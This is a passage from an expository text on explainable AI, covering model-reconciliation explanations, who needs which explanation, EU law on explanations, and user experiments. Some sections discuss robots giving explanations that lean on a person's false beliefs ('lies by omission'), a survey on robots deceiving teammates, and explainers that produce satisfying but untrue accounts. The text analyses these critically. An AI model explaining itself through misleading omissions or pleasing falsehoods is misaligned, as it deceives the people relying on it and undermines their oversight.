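A monotonic explanation is never shorter than a minimal one, but it doesn't always include the minimal one's facts. Chakraborti and colleagues' original example is the Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Tucking the arm also makes it crouch. A human who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucks its arm, and the minimal explanation is that it can't move unless the arm is tucked. If the human later learns that the robot must also crouch, the plan seems to lack a step. The monotonic explanation avoids this by giving two different facts, that moving requires crouching and that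 tucking the arm makes the robot crouch.

Minimal explanations can also undermine one another over time. If the courtyard is closed tomorrow, the hospital robot will take the basement and have to reveal that the door is open. The supervisor may then wonder why it didn't go that way today.

### Are minimal explanations lies by omission?

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), who helped develop the framework, raise this objection themselves in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*. They observe that one could accuse a robot that gives minimal explanations of "lies by omission", because it may rely on the human's false beliefs to keep its explanations short. They make a similar remark about a robot that first asks what the human believes and then uses the answer to say less. In the robot's defense, they point out that people also select among causes when they explain. In the rest of their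 discussion, they use "lies" only when the robot communicates something it knows to be false.

The accusation fits the hospital robot, because "The bridge is closed" is enough only if the supervisor wrongly thinks that the basement is locked. Under Grice's maxim of quantity, the robot can leave out what the supervisor already knows, such as how long the courtyard route takes, but it is much less clear that it can stay silent about a mistaken belief. Still, calling this a lie seems too harsh, since the supervisor has correctly concluded that the courtyard was the best route, and a robot that corrected every mistaken belief before each delivery would be a nuisance.

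The omission becomes serious if the recipient relies on the belief for something else. In a fire, a supervisor who thinks the basement is locked may send people the wrong way. The monotonic explanation wouldn't prevent this, because it protects only the supervisor's judgment of the robot's route and doesn't mention the door either.

The lender can do the same thing. Suppose the applicant thinks that only income and debt count. The expected score is 6 − 6 = 0, so the applicant expects to get the loan. Learning that each missed payment subtracts four points lowers the expected score to −4 and makes the refusal look right. Learning about the address as well would raise the score only to −3, so the explanation is monotonic as well as minimal. But an applicant who wants to know whether the lender treats recent migrants fairly most needs to hear about the address. The framework requires only that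 the decision follow from the model, so an explainer who wants to avoid a complaint could satisfy it without mentioning the address.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 online participants about misleading teammates in an imaginary rescue team. In one scenario, a team member could justify a roundabout route by listing several piles of rubble, or by falsely saying that a certain door was blocked. Across the scenarios, some participants accepted misleading a teammate for the sake of the team and others rejected it, with few in between. About 60% accepted the lie about the door when it was told to a robot. Once participants learned that the teammate would find out, this support persisted only for lies told to robots.

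Sreedharan and colleagues take such results to mean that laypeople are at least open to deception that is sure to help the team. That is a generous reading of a divided sample, and the question was about false statements rather than omissions. A true summary may often be as short as a white lie. The survey also included a short, true explanation that two parts of the building weren't connected on the upper part of the map, although the planner hadn't reasoned in those terms. Only 15% objected to this explanation when both teammates were human.

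### When the explainer misjudges the recipient

All of these calculations require H, but in practice no one supplies it. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed in 2017 that the robot had the human's model in the same formal language as its own, and that the human could work out the best plan as well as the robot could. The 2018 experiment casts doubt on the second assumption, since participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the robot's plan was the best one on their own map. The researchers attributed this partly to a scoring system that rewarded caution and partly to the effort of comparing routes.

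If the robot is unsure about particular beliefs, it can consider every combination. With k uncertain points there are 2ᵏ possible versions of H, so one example from Sreedharan and colleagues, which has four uncertain points, has sixteen versions. Sreedharan and colleagues define the robustness of an explanation as the total probability of the versions in which it works. Suppose the hospital robot estimates a 70% chance that the supervisor thinks the basement is locked, and a 30% chance that they know it is open but have not heard about the elevator. The robustness of {bridge} is then 0.7, and the robustness of {bridge, elevator} is 1.

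Explanations that work for every version of H tend to include things the recipient already knows, which can be annoying and may reduce trust. The robot could first ask what the recipient knows. In one of Sreedharan and colleagues' examples, the robot asks whether the commander knows that a path has collapsed, the commander says yes, and the robot has nothing left to explain. But questions also reveal information. If the robot asks a supervisor, "Did you think the basement was locked?", the supervisor will suspect that it isn't.

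A wrong guess about H can be worse than an uncertain one. If the robot wrongly assumes that the supervisor has heard about the bridge, it will say nothing to explain the courtyard. Some methods learn from people's reactions instead of modeling their beliefs. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a program that learns to predict whether each step of a plan will make sense to people after they have received certain messages, then picks the messages that take the least effort to communicate while making every step acceptable. This version uses only messages that are true of the robot's model. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) warns that without that restriction, such methods may end up producing whatever users find satisfying, whether or not it is true.

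Beliefs also change while the robot is acting. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, represent this by adding a hypothesis that the robot works in some way the human hasn't thought of. Suppose the hospital supervisor gives this hypothesis a 5% chance at first, and is otherwise sure that the robot takes the fastest route in H. If such a robot would choose the courtyard only 2% of the time, while an unknown kind of robot would choose each of the three routes equally often, then after one trip through the courtyard the probability of the unknown kind is

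(0.05 × ⅓) / (0.05 × ⅓ + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.47

One surprising trip has raised the supervisor's doubt from 5% to 47%. By the time the robot explains itself, the supervisor may have decided that it can't cross bridges. "The bridge is closed today" doesn't correct that theory, which wasn't in H when the robot computed its explanation.

The robot's own model can also be wrong, in which case the human should correct the robot. A program that treats every difference between R and H as the human's mistake will instead give persuasive explanations for its own errors. Sreedharan and colleagues describe RADAR, a planning assistant for firefighters, which proposed alerting a fire chief before sending out either large engines or rescuers. When the commander asked why, RADAR replied that its model required the alert in both cases. The commander accepted this for the rescuers but rejected it for the engines,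 and RADAR changed its model and made a new plan. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) addresses similar disagreements between assistive robots and their users about the state of the world.

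## What users, experts, affected people and regulators need to know

Designers usually sort the recipients of explanations into groups and prepare one explanation for each group. A hospital robot that works with the same supervisor every day can gradually learn what that supervisor believes, but a lender knows almost nothing about the beliefs of its thousands of applicants, so it can't tailor an explanation to each of them in the same way. Grouping works only if the groups correspond to what people do with an explanation. A loan officer and an applicant may be equally curious about a refusal, but they belong in different groups because they have different decisions to make about it.

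### What each recipient has to decide

The hypothetical lender's formula, s = 2I − 3D − 4M + Y, gave the refused applicant a score of −3, and approval requires a score of at least zero.

Suppose the lender offers credit through a furniture shop, where a sales assistant types in the customer's details. The assistant is a lay user, someone who operates the system without knowing much about lending or the model. When the system refuses a customer, the assistant has to decide whether to accept the refusal, enter the details again or send the customer to the lender's own staff. A list of the four figures the system received would help the assistant decide. If the assistant had typed 20,000 euros of debt for a customer who owed 10,000, the list would let the assistant spot the mistake that had turned an approval (s = 0) into a refusal (s = −3). The weights in the formula would not help, because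 the assistant can neither change them nor judge whether they are sensible.

The loan officer, as a domain expert, has to decide whether to follow the refusal or override it, and may know things about the case that the model doesn't. The officer therefore needs to know how the model weighed one fact against another. A missed payment lowers the score by four points, as much as 20,000 euros of income would add. If the officer knows that the applicant missed the payment because the bank's own system was down that week, the deduction isn't justified, and without it the score would be 1. The officer would also want to know how earlier borrowers with scores near the cutoff had repaid, which the formula doesn't show. Knowing that an income of 45,000 euros would have brought approval wouldn't help, since the officer can't change the applicant's income.

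An affected person may have several decisions to make. The applicant can correct the lender's records, apply again later, or contest the refusal. To correct the records, they need a list of the data the lender used. If the file lists one year at an address where the applicant has lived for four, fixing that entry is enough to get the loan. To apply again, they need to know what they can realistically change and, preferably, when to reapply. Once the missed payment is more than a year old, the same finances will score at least 1, so "apply again after March" would be more useful to most applicants than any explanation of the weights. But this advice doesn't help an applicant who wants to contest the refusal, and it may even discourage them. That applicant needs to know that years at an address affected the decision, and which people this tends to disadvantage.

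A developer has to decide whether to release, change or withdraw the formula, and a single refusal is poor evidence for that decision. Suppose the developer is considering dropping the address term, which would lower the refused applicant's score from −3 to −4. It would also lower nearly everyone else's score, so a developer who wants to approve about as many people as before must lower the cutoff too. If a typical applicant has been at the same address for four years, the new cutoff would be about −4, and the refused applicant would narrowly qualify for the loan even though their score fell. The developer can find this out only by running the formula on many cases. The lender's letter to applicants would be no use, except perhaps as a clue when it contains something bizarre.

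Regulators and courts need different information to check what others have done. A regulator looking into discrimination must decide whether the rule is acceptable for everyone it affects. It needs to know how many people are rejected because of the address term, who they are, and how much worse the lender's predictions would be without it. A court hearing one applicant's case needs to know which version of the formula was in force when the decision was made, which figures went into it, and whether the lender told the applicant the truth. A summary is of little use to either unless the lender also provides the material needed to check it.

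### Sorting by role, by knowledge and by task

Researchers most often sort the recipients of explanations by role. In 2018 Richard Tomsett and colleagues proposed six roles: creators, who build the system; operators, who feed it data and read its outputs; executors, who act on those outputs; decision-subjects, whom the actions affect; data-subjects, whose records trained the model; and examiners, who audit it. In a lending system, for example, the sales assistant is an operator and the loan officer is an executor. Past borrowers, who are easy to forget, are data-subjects because the model was trained on their repayment records.

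Lists of roles tend to grow. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, describe a later list that combined Tomsett's with two others to reach about ten groups, then suggest a dozen more, from procurement officers to guardians. They also observe that many published matches between roles and needs are speculative. Some products nonetheless use such matches. IBM's AI Explainability 360 demonstration has separate screens for a bank customer, a loan officer and a data scientist. The screens become more complex in that order, moving from example cases to large-scale views of the data.

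Harini Suresh and colleagues argued in 2021 that classifying people by role conflates what they know with what they want, so they describe the two separately. Knowledge may come from formal study, practical use or personal experience, and it may concern machine learning, the subject matter or the setting in which the system operates. Goals range from long-term ones, such as deciding whether to trust a model, to the immediate task. A retired actuary who applies for a loan is an affected person with expert knowledge. A newly arrived migrant may know no statistics but will understand better than most developers why new migrants keep changing address. This approach is harder to apply than sorting by role, because a lender knows who is an applicant and who is an employee but would have to ask people what they know.

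In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) still group people by role, but as the first step of a design process. The designer asks who needs the explanation, then what to explain, then how to deliver it. For the first question, the researchers sort people into four groups and rate each group's knowledge. For the second, they compare methods by whether they explain one decision or the whole model, whether they describe the model's behavior or its internal workings, and how much model access and computing power they require. For the third, the designer chooses among numbers, pictures, text and interactive tools. The table summarizes the researchers' suggestions, which they developed mainly with language-processing systems in mind.

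| Group | Knowledge of the field | Technical knowledge | Goal | Suggested methods | Suggested formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | low | high | find and fix faults | feature attributions, study of the model's internals | numbers, pictures |
| Operators, such as doctors and bankers | high | low | use outputs in decisions | counterfactuals | pictures, text, interactive tools |
| Validators, such as auditors | medium | medium | check fairness and compliance | feature attributions, counterfactuals | pictures, text |
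| Subjects, such as patients and customers | low | low | understand, contest or trust a decision | counterfactuals | text, interactive tools |

The scheme improves on a bare list of roles because it makes designers say why a method suits someone. Its matches between methods and groups are less secure. It suggests a counterfactual for bankers, but a loan officer deciding whether to override a refusal needs the breakdown more. Dhar and colleagues' own example also departs from their table. They imagine a hospital model that predicts which patients with chronic heart failure will be back within 30 days, and they give the clinician, an operator, a bar chart of SHAP values, although the table matches such attributions with developers and validators. Their text describes interactive tools as especially attractive to developers, validators and skilled operators, while the table assigns them to operators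 and subjects. Dhar and colleagues call the matches starting points rather than recommendations, and that seems right, because in the hospital example the clinician's task and the hospital's budget shape the design more than the clinician's group does.

Rating subjects low on both kinds of knowledge also risks giving designers a reason to tell them less. Dhar and colleagues complain that developers and auditors get rich access to a model while patients and applicants often get "vague rationales", and that people frequently learn enough to comply with a decision but not to challenge it. They point out that choosing the clinician as the recipient in their hospital example already leaves out the patient. They add that a senior cardiologist and an overworked junior doctor may need different explanations even though both are clinicians.

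One person can also hold several roles. A developer who audits a model becomes a validator. The loan officer uses the system to decide a case, then has to explain the decision to the refused applicant, which requires a different breakdown from the one used to make it. Sorting by role works better if the designer ties each explanation to a task and lets people switch explanations as their tasks change.

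### What professionals ask for

Most of these schemes come from researchers' reasoning about what people ought to need, but Hoffman and colleagues interviewed some of the people concerned. They spoke to 18 mid-career and senior professionals, 16 of them men, who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. The group included former military personnel, government and private-sector scientists, and consultants, all with postgraduate degrees. Many of the systems they had worked with were for military command, intelligence analysis or planning. The interviews lasted 23 minutes on average, and the researchers summarized them in a "Playbook" that lists what people in each role want explained, whom they need to be able to consult, and what an explainer should be careful about.

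Only about half of the participants said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they were getting. Several said they didn't need to know how a system worked. Yet 11 of the 18 said that they, or people in other roles, sometimes had to look at the technical details. These findings are compatible if the need depends on the situation, such as whether the system has just done something strange. If so, showing loan officers the full breakdown with every application would usually waste their time, but they would still need access to it in some cases.

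People in different roles often wanted the same thing explained in the same way. This is probably partly because all but two participants had worked in more than one role. The finding is more convincing because the consent form said the research was meant to help tailor explanations to people's roles, which should have encouraged participants to ask for something specific to theirs. Many wanted to know about the data, including what data the developers had trained the system on, what biases the data contained and whether it matched the cases at hand. They asked about the data more often than about the system's inner workings.

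They were also more interested in how a system behaved in general than in why it had made a particular decision. Hoffman and colleagues contrast this with XAI research, which concentrates on particular decisions. Participants wanted to see cases at the edge of what a system could handle, and liked to change the inputs and watch what happened. With the lender's formula, a loan officer could move the debt figure up and down until the decision flipped, and so find the cutoff without anyone explaining it.

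Many participants had to pass explanations on to other people. One who analyzed intelligence for commanders said, "I don't like using something that I can't explain", and described backing up a tool's answer with a separate analysis or not using the tool at all. The Playbook therefore says that lawyers must be able to explain a system to their clients and trainers to their trainees. An explanation that satisfies its first recipient may still not help them explain the system to someone else. For example, a loan officer who reads the breakdown easily might not know how to explain it to an applicant.

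Participants often gave their highest praise to conversations with someone who knew the system. Five complained that the explanations they received were pitched at the wrong level, and many had gone to developers, other users or online videos instead. The Playbook therefore lists access to trusted engineers and experienced practitioners alongside the content that people want. A lender could follow this advice fairly easily by giving loan officers the name of someone on the modeling team.

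The other studies that Hoffman and colleagues cite also drew on professionals. One interviewed 20 user-experience specialists, and another ran a focus group with 12 developers and users. A workshop of people from industry, universities, law and policy concluded that explanations should match the actions their recipients can take. These samples are small, and the Playbook's researchers recruited participants through their own contacts. The studies are good evidence that a job title is a poor guide to what someone needs, but much weaker evidence about applicants or patients, since nobody took part as a person whom a system had turned down. Someone refused a loan can't ring the developer, and is probably less relaxed about not knowing how the system works than a professional who uses it every day. The law gives the most detailed statement of what an explanation for affected people must contain.

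### An explanation for the applicant, a file for the court

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known in court papers as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK asked how the assessment worked. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Dun & Bradstreet supplied a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". There were signs that this was untrue, since the information CK received suggested a very good credit standing, while the actual assessment had marked her as a bad risk.

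An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done its duty without its having supplied anything more. CK went back to court, and the Viennese judges appointed an expert to say what the company owed her. The expert's list was long:

- the personal data that had gone into each factor
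- the mathematical formula
- the value CK had received on each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

For the invented applicant, this would mean the four figures, the formula, the four contributions and a table of other people's results, which is close to what a regulator would want. The Viennese court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether an affected person was entitled to this information. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice distinguished between affected people and regulators.

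The GDPR gives people the right to express their point of view on an automated decision and to contest it. Because people can't make full use of that right unless they understand the reasons for the decision, the judges concluded that they also have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data the company used, however complicated the system is. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough on its own.

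The judges therefore rejected the formula because most people could not use it to object to anything, even though a complete formula is as faithful as an explanation can be. They did not forbid companies to provide one, and some applicants might prefer a formula if it has only four terms. They suggested that the Viennese court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues had proposed for roughly this purpose eight years earlier.

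The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must also be faithful. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the one it described to CK, the company must explain the procedure behind the real one, and a plausible account about equal weights is not enough. The judgment doesn't deal with approximations, so it is unclear how closely a post hoc explanation from a method like LIME must match the model to count as describing what the company actually did.

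Dun & Bradstreet had argued that disclosing anything further would reveal a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where this would compromise a business secret, but the Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when the information includes other people's data, as the expert's list of scores would have.

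If the invented lender faced the same claim, it would have to give the applicant a short, true account in plain words. It would also have to show the formula to the authority if it wanted to keep it from the applicant. This division of labor is sensible because the authority can compare the account with the formula and the applicant can't. But it depends on the applicant complaining, and someone who receives a clear and convincing account has little reason to complain, even if the account is wrong. CK had an unusual advantage because the information she received contradicted the refusal.

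### The AI Act and the supervisors

The EU's AI Act has a separate article for each audience, and Article 86 is for affected people. It applies when a deployer, the law's term for an organization that uses an AI system, makes a decision based on output from certain high-risk systems. According to the text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86*, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human makes with the help of an AI system. If the loan officer had seriously considered the case before confirming the refusal, the applicant might have no claim under the GDPR rules but could still have one under Article 86.

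Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The systems must also come with instructions that are complete, correct and comprehensible to deployers. A bank that buys its scoring system from another company needs this information before it can explain anything to an applicant, but Article 13 gives the applicant no right to see it.

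Articles 13 and 86 now have different starting dates. High-risk systems include those used in credit, as the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* notes, and most of the rules for them were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed these rules, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 13 will apply to credit scoring and similar uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The postponement does not mention Article 86, which has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date in the amended law as reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*.

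This right may have little practical effect for now. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the rules determining which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. The Act also exempts the providers and users of a high-risk system that was on the market before December 2027 unless its design changes significantly afterward, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Every credit scoring system in use today meets that cutoff. Read literally, the exemption would leave Article 86 with almost nothing to apply to until December 2027, and a lender that never redesigned its system might never have to give anyone an explanation under it. A court could reject that reading because it would make the article's early starting date pointless. The applicant's rights under the GDPR don't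 depend on any of these dates.

Financial supervisors are also concerned with whether a bank's models could endanger the bank. In a paper on explanations addressed to supervisors, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could accept a model that is hard to explain if it performs better than the alternatives and the bank adds safeguards. When banks use such models to calculate how much capital they must hold, supervisors could limit the models to certain kinds of risk. This approach is reasonable for supervisors, because a model that predicts defaults more accurately makes the bank safer even if nobody can say exactly how it does so. It is much worse for a refused applicant, because better predictions on average give that person no way to show that this particular prediction was wrong. A bank could therefore satisfy its supervisor with test results and safeguards but still be unable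 to tell refused applicants anything useful.

### Enough for the law, too little to object

European consumer groups doubt that people can currently use their rights. BEUC, their umbrella organization, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that consumers can't challenge unfair, discriminatory or mistaken decisions without any insight into why an algorithm made them. BEUC had campaigned for Article 86, and it insists that explanations under that article must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. This is a stricter standard than clarity, because an explanation can easily be clear without helping someone challenge the decision.

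Suppose the lender writes to the applicant: "We considered your income, your debts, any payments you missed in the past year and how long you have lived at your address. If you had not missed a payment, we would have approved the loan." The letter is short, true and easy to follow. It lists all the data the lender used and says how changing one item would have altered the result. A national court might well find that it meets the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

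The applicant can use this letter to dispute the missed payment, which is all the explanation needs to allow if the bank recorded the payment by mistake. The applicant also learns that the address counted, which the lender's earlier explanation did not reveal. But the applicant does not learn that three more years there would have led to approval. Nothing in the letter suggests that the address might be worth objecting to, and an applicant who suspected this would still have no figures on how other recent migrants had fared.

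A stricter reading of the judgment would help somewhat. In its non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court says that people must be able to understand both which of their data a company used and how it used them. On that reading, the lender would have to say that a short stay at an address lowers the score relative to a long one, but not how often this decides a case. Those figures would have to come from the lender's records of other applicants. In a dispute over trade secrets, an authority that receives such material has to decide how much of it the applicant may see. Whether the lender should use the address at all is a separate question.

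Few applicants could use the regulator's file, so sending it to them would not solve the problem. A better letter would add one sentence saying that people who have lived at their address for only a short time need stronger finances to be approved. This is no harder to understand than the sentence about the missed payment, and it would give a recent migrant a reason to go to the regulator, which can obtain the figures. But Article 86 entitles people only to the "main elements" of a decision, and doesn't clearly require the lender to include this sentence.

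## Experiments that compare recipients

Designers and lawmakers who sort people into groups assume that an explanation that helps one group may fail another. Researchers can test this by showing the same explanations to people who differ in some respect and comparing the results. They measure several outcomes that are easy to confuse. Preference is which explanation people like best. Perceived understanding is how well people think they understand a system, usually rated on a scale from 1 to 5. Actual understanding is what they can demonstrate, for example by answering questions about how the system works. An applicant might like a colorful chart of the hypothetical lender's decision, feel sure they understood it, and still wrongly predict that paying off 5,000 euros of debt would bring approval. Many studies also measure trust, and people can trust a system they misunderstand.

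### When a difference calls for tailoring

A difference between groups doesn't by itself justify giving them different explanations. Suppose the lender tests a full breakdown and a counterfactual explanation on both loan officers and applicants, then scores their actual understanding out of 10.

| | Full breakdown | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers | 8 | 6 |
| Applicants | 3 | 6 |

If the groups are the same size, the average score is 5.5 when everyone gets the breakdown, 6 when everyone gets the counterfactual, and 7 when each group gets the explanation it understands better. If the officers had scored 9 with the counterfactual, they would still have understood more than the applicants, but both groups would have done best with the counterfactual, so the lender could have given it to everyone.

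Statisticians call the pattern in the table a crossover interaction, because the better explanation for one group is the worse one for the other. A study that shows every participant the same kind of explanation can't detect this pattern, however much the participants differ.

### Knowing the subject

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found only five studies that analyzed how differences in experience affected the results, and their findings conflict. In one, senior physicians performed better than junior ones, while another found no significant difference. In a third, experienced people gained more from AI with explanations than from AI alone, while the least experienced had the largest drop in performance when they used the system with explanations. If that result holds up, hospitals would have good reason to treat experienced and inexperienced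 users differently.

Recent work also suggests that experts don't always understand what an AI system has done. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 8 experts and 12 novices thought aloud while using AI to build a predictive model. The experts averaged 51% on questions about the resulting work, more than twice the novices' average, but three of the eight scored zero. Experts with low scores had left most of the work to the AI, and one had not looked at any of its intermediate steps. The study didn't test explanations, but it suggests that an expert who doesn't look at an explanation will understand no more than a novice.

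Earlier experiments controlled expertise more tightly. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) tested the same people on familiar and unfamiliar scripts. The 96 participants, all native English speakers, checked an image classifier's labels for handwritten digits in Arabic numerals and in Kannada, an Indian script. Each label came with an explanation by example, which showed three similar images from the classifier's training data. Participants judged 21 digits in each script, nine of them wrongly labeled, and rated how helpful the examples were.

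| | Arabic numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels recognized as correct | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels recognized as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of examples for correct labels (1–5) | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of examples for wrong labels (1–5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Average time on correct labels | 11.5 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| Average time on wrong labels | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

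With unfamiliar digits, people missed more than half of the errors. They spent no longer on these errors than on errors in familiar digits, and found the examples at least as helpful. Their trust in the system didn't differ significantly between the two scripts. Since everyone saw both scripts, differences in age or personality can't explain the results.

Ford and Keane had no group that judged the digits without explanations. They conclude that the examples didn't help people spot errors in the unfamiliar Kannada script, but their design can't establish this, because errors in that script may be harder to see. They suggest showing novices how much a digit can vary before it becomes a different one, which is sensible but would need a separate test.

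Han and colleagues varied the explanation as well as the recipient's expertise. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to imagine advising an organization on whether to adopt various image classifiers. There were three tasks:

- telling male from female monarch butterflies, which the researchers taught to the students but not to the doctors
- telling monarchs from viceroys, a similar species, which they taught to both groups
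- telling lobar pneumonia from a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) on chest X-rays, which they taught to neither group because doctors already know it

This design separates expertise from profession. If expertise is what matters, the doctors should respond like laypeople to the male and female butterflies and like experts to the X-rays. The two groups should also respond alike to the two species.

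The researchers invented the classifiers and their explanations. Each explanation highlighted either the relevant part of the image, which made it plausible, or an irrelevant part. It also had a faithfulness score of about 0.05 or 0.95, which represented the share of similar cases in which the explanation's output matched the classifier's. The researchers told participants how to read the score, then asked them to rate each classifier from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The table shows how much a plausible highlight or a high score raised the average rating, with asterisks for statistically significant results.

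| Task and group | Plausible highlight, high score | Plausible highlight, low score | High score, plausible highlight | High score, implausible highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly sexes, taught students | 1.50* | 1.05* | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Butterfly sexes, untaught doctors | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80* |
| X-rays, students | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| X-rays, doctors | 1.81* | 1.11* | 0.82 | 0.11 |

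The doctors followed the highlights on X-rays but not on butterflies, so their profession alone doesn't explain their behavior. A few minutes of teaching made students respond to butterflies much as the doctors responded to X-rays. When both groups had learned to tell the two butterfly species apart, they followed the highlights and largely ignored the score.

The evidence about laypeople is much weaker. Only one of the four lay comparisons was significant, and neither of the two on X-rays was, although Han and colleagues say that laypeople's trust follows faithfulness. Small groups and a strict significance threshold may partly explain the lack of significant results. They divided the usual 0.05 by their 36 tests, which gives 0.0014. The paper prints 0.0001, but the results it marks as significant fit the correct figure. Even the significant result shows only that laypeople used a number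 that someone had just explained to them. Real explanations seldom come with such a number, and nothing in the experiment suggests that laypeople could detect an unfaithful explanation without one.

The experts were sometimes right to rely on plausibility. If a faithful explanation highlights the wrong part of an X-ray, the classifier is using the wrong evidence, like the one that recognized wolves by the snow behind them, and a doctor should reject the classifier. But an unfaithful explanation reveals little about the classifier, so what it highlights should hardly affect the rating. It still moved the doctors' average rating by more than a point on a scale from −2 to 2. This result is worrying for anyone who explains AI systems to specialists, because an explanation could win their trust by matching medical knowledge even when it misdescribes the model.

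Expertise can also make people too skeptical. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with novices on tutoring decisions. Novices were more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but tutors were more likely to reject it when it was right. Novices were more accurate overall, as one would expect if the AI was usually right.

Smaller differences in knowledge seem to matter less. In Sun's experiment on checking factual claims, already knowing something about a claim didn't affect how often people agreed with the AI. It hardly affected their ratings of the explanations either, except that people who knew nothing about a claim found an explanation of the verdict more useful than none. This doesn't contradict the results with doctors, because knowing a little about one claim is very different from having medical training.

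### Knowing about AI

People who know AI seem to want different things from an explanation than people who know the subject. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), people who know the subject can often judge a case from the raw data, so they rely less on local explanations. They care more about how the model works overall, while people who know AI ask for details of how developers trained and tested it.

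In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), novices rated explanations more favorably than experts did, but the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). Novices also tended to trust the system more readily, and experts complained more about missing detail. Even a significant difference in ratings would not have shown that novices understood the explanations better, since they may just have been less aware of what was missing.

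The largest experiment on AI knowledge also measured only perceptions. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, recruited 96 undergraduates from an AI course and 83 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. The two groups had similar ages and levels of education. Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots fetching supplies across a field of boulders and a river of lava. All three robots made exactly the same moves. Their software estimated the value of each possible move and chose the highest, so the robots differed only in what they displayed:

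- reasons for each move in plain language
- an announcement of each move, such as "I will move right", with no reason
- the estimated values of the possible moves, as numbers without labels

Participants then ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired, and whether they deserved a second chance after failing.

Both groups ranked the robot with reasons highest overall, but they differed about the other two. The odds of ranking the robot with numbers higher were about twice as great for AI students as for participants without an AI background. The AI students found this robot less understandable than the one that announced its moves, but more intelligent. Participants without an AI background preferred the robot that announced its moves to the one with numbers on every quality except intelligence, where they had no clear preference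 among the three robots.

Their comments help explain why. Many AI students took the numbers as a sign of a sound method and thought they could use them to find faults, even when they didn't know what the numbers meant. A few worked out that the robot chose the move with the highest number. But the numbers don't show why the robot came to rate one move above another, so they would be less useful for finding faults than these students thought. People without an AI background were sometimes impressed because they couldn't understand the numbers. One wrote of the robot's output, "Because I could not understand [it], I deemed it to be intelligent."

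This is good evidence that a background in AI affects which displays impress people. Ehsan and colleagues didn't ask anyone to predict a move or explain a failure, so the results don't show that AI students understood the robots better. The groups probably also differed in other ways, such as their comfort with mathematics.

The favorite display was also less faithful than the unlabeled numbers. Those numbers were the values the software had actually used, while a separate program wrote the reasons by producing what a person might plausibly say in the same situation. A designer who let participants choose their explanation would therefore have given most of them the robot with human-sounding reasons. Labeling the numbers and briefly explaining how they determined each move might have been more informative, but the experiment didn't include that option.

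### Liking an explanation and understanding it

Tailoring an explanation by asking people which one they want can go wrong, as Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024) show in *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*. They first interviewed 12 people about a graph, a diagram of linked points, that explained why a system had recommended a book. Most liked the graph but wanted more information about the books. The researchers redesigned the graph accordingly, then compared it with a sentence of text and a SHAP chart in a study of 66 people.

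The graph was the most popular of the three explanations. Participants ranked it first 29 times and last 13 times, while more than half ranked the SHAP chart last. But they scored higher on what the researchers call objective understanding with text than with the graph (p = 0.046), and perceived understanding didn't differ significantly among the three.

The measure of understanding somewhat favored the text explanation, however. Delarue and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with statements about the recommender, including one that it had suggested the book because it was similar to earlier choices, which was exactly what the text explanation said. The lines in the graph showed which books had readers in common, which could easily suggest that other readers' tastes had counted for more. Part of the text's advantage may therefore have come from its content rather than its format.

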